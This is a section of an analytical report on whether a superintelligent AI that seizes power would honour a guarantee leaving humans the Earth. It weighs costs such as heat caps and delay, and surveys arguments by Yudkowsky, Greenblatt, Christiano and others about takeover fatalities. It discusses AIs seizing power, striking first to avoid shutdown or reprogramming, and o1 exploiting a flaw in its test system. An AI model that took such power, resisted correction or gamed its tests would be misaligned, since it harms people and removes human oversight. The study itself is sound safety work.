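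For these two channels, checking what the AI does is more practical than measuring what happens to people. Inspectors can verify that it holds no land, leases or debts in the reserve and that its messages stay within an agreed length and pace.

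## What keeping the guarantee would cost the AI

Inspections can show whether an AI is keeping its guarantee, but they don't give it a reason to. How strong a reason it needs depends on how much it gives up by keeping the guarantee. A superintelligent AI that draws on most of the Sun's output, or on other stars as well, gives up almost nothing. It gives up much more in the early years, when nearly all its industry is on Earth.

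### The price in each channel

If solar collectors at 0.5 AU turned edge-on whenever they crossed the Earth's corridor of sunlight, the swarm would lose about 1 part in 180,000 of its output. That is far more than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. But collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that missed the planet, so the net loss could be much closer to the Earth's share.

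The swarm's heat is a bigger problem. By a calculation made for this report, a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would add about 340 W/m² of infrared, 3,400 times the suggested cap of 0.1 W/m². Unless the AI directed the heat away from the Earth, the cap would limit the swarm to 0.03% of the Sun's output. That is still more than five billion times the energy humanity uses, but the AI would be giving up nearly all the energy a full swarm could collect. To build a full swarm, it would have to aim the heat elsewhere, for example with radiators that always keep a thin edge towards the planet. Nobody has estimated what that would require.

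**Heat and atmosphere.** The same cap allows the AI about 50 TW on the ground. An economy that started at humanity's energy use and doubled every year would reach the cap in 16 months and would then have to grow in space. An industry that can copy itself in a year could spend that year building machines for space instead, so the cap might delay growth only briefly if the machines worked as well there. Limits on smoke and gases would also restrict the AI less as its factories moved to space.

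An AI that wants to spread as far as possible loses access to some galaxies if it delays. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by about one light-year a year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so each year of delay reduces it by about 1 part in 5.5 billion, and each month by about 1 part in 66 billion.

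**Trade.** An AI that may not buy land gives up the power it could have generated there. Solar panels on all the world's cropland would produce about 180 TW, nine times what humanity uses. That is a large loss for an AI confined to the Earth, but only about half a trillionth of the Sun's output.

If the AI gave up the power to steer people, it would lose whatever it could have persuaded them to allow, such as a higher heat cap. It would also be less secure, because an AI that may neither enter the reserve nor break into its computers can't easily tell whether people there are building a rival. A one-in-a-million chance that a rival would take half its resources is an expected loss of 1 part in 2 million, thousands of times what it would lose by waiting a year. Posting guards everywhere would take few resources, but guards inside the reserve would count as entry. People could reduce this expected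 loss by promising not to build a superintelligent AI and letting the existing one check for large computing centres from outside.

All these burdens except the last shrink as the AI expands into space. People will also lose their ability to damage it over the same period, so they will become unable to enforce the guarantee at about the time it becomes easy to keep.

### Why an AI might not pay even $77

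The billionaire in Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison is Bernard Arnault, who heads the luxury goods group LVMH and had about $170 billion. Yudkowsky uses it to answer people who expect a superintelligent AI to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He argues that the size of a fortune is very weak evidence of whether its owner will spend $77 on a particular thing. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

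People could not buy the sunlight either, unless they offered something that the AI could not make for itself with the same sunlight. Arnault might value a cookie at more than $77, but he would not pay $77 for it if he could get one for less elsewhere.

The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs on ever harder problems, and solving those takes persistence. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. He argues that an AI content with a few gigawatts would be less profitable, so companies would go on to build a more ambitious one. The o1 case is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited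 resources for itself.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument without the billionaire. Its page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that most people could easily afford the sugar to feed the nearest anthill but never do. It adds that the AI would start out on Earth, where the oceans would be a convenient coolant, and that sparing the oceans would slow it down.

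Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, around $100 million by one estimate, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. The reply was that he chooses causes he cares about, and an AI would have many other candidates for its generosity, including older AIs.

Another reader made the better objection that people are not asking for a gift, because they already live on the Earth and only want to keep it. Many people who never give to strangers would refuse to rob one, even for a large profit. A territorial guarantee strengthens the objection, since an AI that violated it would be breaking its word as well as taking something. But the distinction between taking and not giving matters only to an AI that cares about it. An AI that cares only about how much matter and energy it ends up using would count the same $77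 cost whether it was giving people the Earth or letting them keep it.

A third objection compared the Earth to a national park. Humans protect about a sixth of the world's land, and the Earth would be a far smaller share of an AI's resources. Someone replied that people mostly protect land of little economic value, partly for their own enjoyment, and have never set aside all of Africa for its wild apes. Both are right about the history, which suggests that a powerful species may well keep a reserve but will choose its borders to serve its own interests.

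### Christiano, Soares and Greenblatt on small motives

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares (2023) argued that even the energy in living things would be worth taking. Citing from memory, he said that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it, and he argued that the extra speed could let the AI reach more galaxies. The ratio is about right. All life on Earth holds very roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to supply humanity for 30 years, but the Sun releases that much in about 50 microseconds.

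The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes such as protecting species they will never see. Christiano therefore thought that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the resources at stake. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mostly because AIs might fight one another or kill people while seizing power.

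Soares accepted that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans, but doubted that existing people would benefit. He thought such an AI would more likely build an improved imitation of humans, just as people who loved nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He thought it unlikely that humanity would survive but stay confined to the Solar System, an outcome close to what a planetary guarantee offers.

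In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers misaligned AIs (ones that act against their developers' intentions) that have seized effectively all power. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay such AIs by less than a month, and that preserving the Earth would probably reduce their long-run resources by less than a billionth.

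He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. He puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%, made up of 15% from industrial growth, about 5% from the takeover itself and 4% from AIs that want people dead. On average, he expects half of all people to die.

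Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so these figures are best read as one careful person's guesses. The figures also leave out AIs that gain power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals. A territorial guarantee is meant to produce such AIs, so the guarantee's chances could be better than his figures suggest.

One critic objected that valuing something slightly does not lead to spending a little on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy or more, and an AI that likes the Earth a little could still prefer a galaxy.

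The dispute can be stated in two formulas. Let R be the AI's total resources, c the share it gives up to preserve the Earth, and w the weight it puts on doing so:

- If the AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it preserves the Earth only if w is greater than cR. The richer it gets, the more it has to care.
- If the AI values each doubling of its resources equally, it preserves the Earth if w is greater than about c. A weight of a few billionths is enough however rich it becomes.

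Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources, whatever the total. He pointed out that hardly any human would kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. That is a fair description of people, but nobody knows whether training gives AIs values structured the same way, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

### Survival is cheaper than a territory

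An AI could keep humans alive without leaving them the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to do so might still boil the oceans while it kept people alive in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as digital copies, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources, a thousandth of his upper estimate for preserving the planet.

The table compares the power each option needs with the Sun's total output. The last column applies the same fraction to Arnault's $170 billion. The figure for shelters assumes that growing food under lamps takes a hundred times as much energy as people's bodies use.

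| What the AI provides | Power | Equivalent share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | 0.8 TW | 0.04 cents |
| Shelters with food grown under lamps | 80 TW | 4 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 173,000 TW | $77 |
| A clear corridor at 0.5 AU, with no collectors behind it | 2 billion TW | $940,000 |

An AI with a motive worth 10 cents on this scale would keep everyone alive but take the planet. Greenblatt's estimate of a 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction therefore does not imply a 75% chance that people would keep any territory. He also does not count becoming a digital copy as death if the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection.

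The kind of motive matters as well as its strength. An AI that cared about human survival would tend to choose whichever arrangement kept humans alive with the fewest resources. An AI that respected what people want would tend to leave them where they are, because most would refuse the shelter. An AI committed to keeping its promises would protect whatever the guarantee mentions, including the dark nights and the rivers. Greenblatt thinks respect for the wishes of existing beings is a fairly natural kind of kindness for an AI to have, but his critics think it is very specific and that training would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

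### What raises the price

The estimate of a billionth assumes a patient AI. If the AI instead valued next year's resources 10% less than this year's, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8% of everything it cared about, roughly 500 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. Greenblatt's argument for small motives starts to fail once a month's delay loses the AI more than one part in a million, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.001% a year. He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with humans. They would also have more reason to break the deal later, if doing so brought quick gains.

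Competition increases the AI's losses in a similar way. Suppose two AIs of equal size both double their industry every year, and one of them pauses for a month to protect the reserve. Its share of their combined industry falls from 50% to 48.6%. A pause of a year would cut it to 33%, and the rival might use its lead to take the rest. If both pause, neither loses share, and the only loss is again the tiny one in galaxies. An AI therefore loses much less by keeping the guarantee if its rivals keep it too, provided that each can check on the others.

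Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources to develop. If he is right, competition matters less, but people would depend entirely on the winner's motives.

Greenblatt also mentions neglect. Large organisations rarely attend to tiny goals unrelated to their main work, because somebody has to remember them and find the time. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but a guarantee could help by turning a vague preference into a list of limits with inspection dates.

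### Whether restraint could pay

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI with no concern for humans could profit from sparing them. He compares the AI to a ruler who cannot be overthrown. If the ruler seizes everything at once, people have no reason to produce more, so a patient ruler takes less each year and collects for longer.

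In Thompson's model, the AI can take S this year and only s in each later year, or it can tax people and receive T every year. It discounts each year's income by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the year before. Taxing is better if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes people if δ is at least about 0.78. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to do so. He treats pollution as another form of theft and concludes that a patient AI would keep pollution at a sustainable level.

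The result depends on s being smaller than T, which means the territory must be worth more to the AI with people on it. If the AI clears the land and its own machines there earn 40 a year, then s is 40, and seizure is better for the AI at every value of δ, by a margin that grows with its patience. In the earlier example of falling wages, a person earned $365 a year, while solar panels on that person's share of cropland could bring in $6,000 before costs. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, so his argument fails where comparative advantage doesn't do that.

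In his model, people are better off if several AIs rule different areas, because they can move to whichever takes least, and the threat of losing them restrains each AI. This protects the people but not a reserve, because a reserve cannot move. People are in a weaker position if the AI has only one chance to take their goods, but they can still refuse to produce more than they need until it pays in advance. Residents of a reserve could do the same, but it would give them no leverage over an AI that wants their sunlight and not their goods.

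In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find the money. But needing the money more would not give them more to offer. The economic argument is weakest in this case, which is also the closest to a territorial guarantee.

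### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, an AI expects humans to switch it off or reprogram it, and each side does best by attacking first. Rights would let the two sides make many small, profitable trades, and the prospect of more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

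They do not think contract law could support a simple promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue". A territorial guarantee is a promise on nearly that scale.

In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Fighting is worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. In general, if the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a share d, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI. As p approaches 1 and d approaches 0, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war shrinks to nothing.

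But a reserve needs very little room. If preserving the Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, it would be worth giving up a thousand times that much to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. For an AI that wants the resources of distant galaxies, the damage would mostly be a delay. People would therefore need to be able to delay the AI for at least as long as keeping the guarantee would. They might manage that while its factories were on Earth, but not once its industry had spread through the Solar System.

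Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for an AI that can win without losing anything and has nothing to gain from trade. "We are dead either way", they write of the case in which the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful. The proposal also fails if the AI is short of energy, because humans need energy too. An AI short of chips could still profit by hiring people, because people do not need chips to live. But a reserve that banned trade to protect its land would lose this source of safety, unless it made an exception for people selling their work.

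Guive Assadi defends a different version in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026). He would let AIs earn wages and own stocks, bonds and land, and he does not assume that they will want to hire humans. One reason this might protect people is that an AI that owns property benefits from rules against theft. But AIs could enforce those rules among themselves and leave humans out, much as the United States protected settlers' titles while it broke up tribal land. The right Assadi would give AIs to own land would also need an exception for the reserve, or the AI could buy it.

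An AI might keep the guarantee for the sake of its reputation, even if humans had nothing to offer it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that by sparing humanity, an AI could show other superintelligent AIs, perhaps from distant stars, that it cooperates, while using few resources. Another answered that such AIs would regard humans as a "type of rocks", too weak to count as partners in any deal. A written guarantee makes the signal clearer, because an AI that keeps a promise to people who cannot punish it gives good evidence that it keeps promises in general. An AI that is sure there are no others would gain nothing from the signal. If several AIs exist, they could make the promise to one another as well as to humans, so that breaking it would wrong a party able to retaliate.
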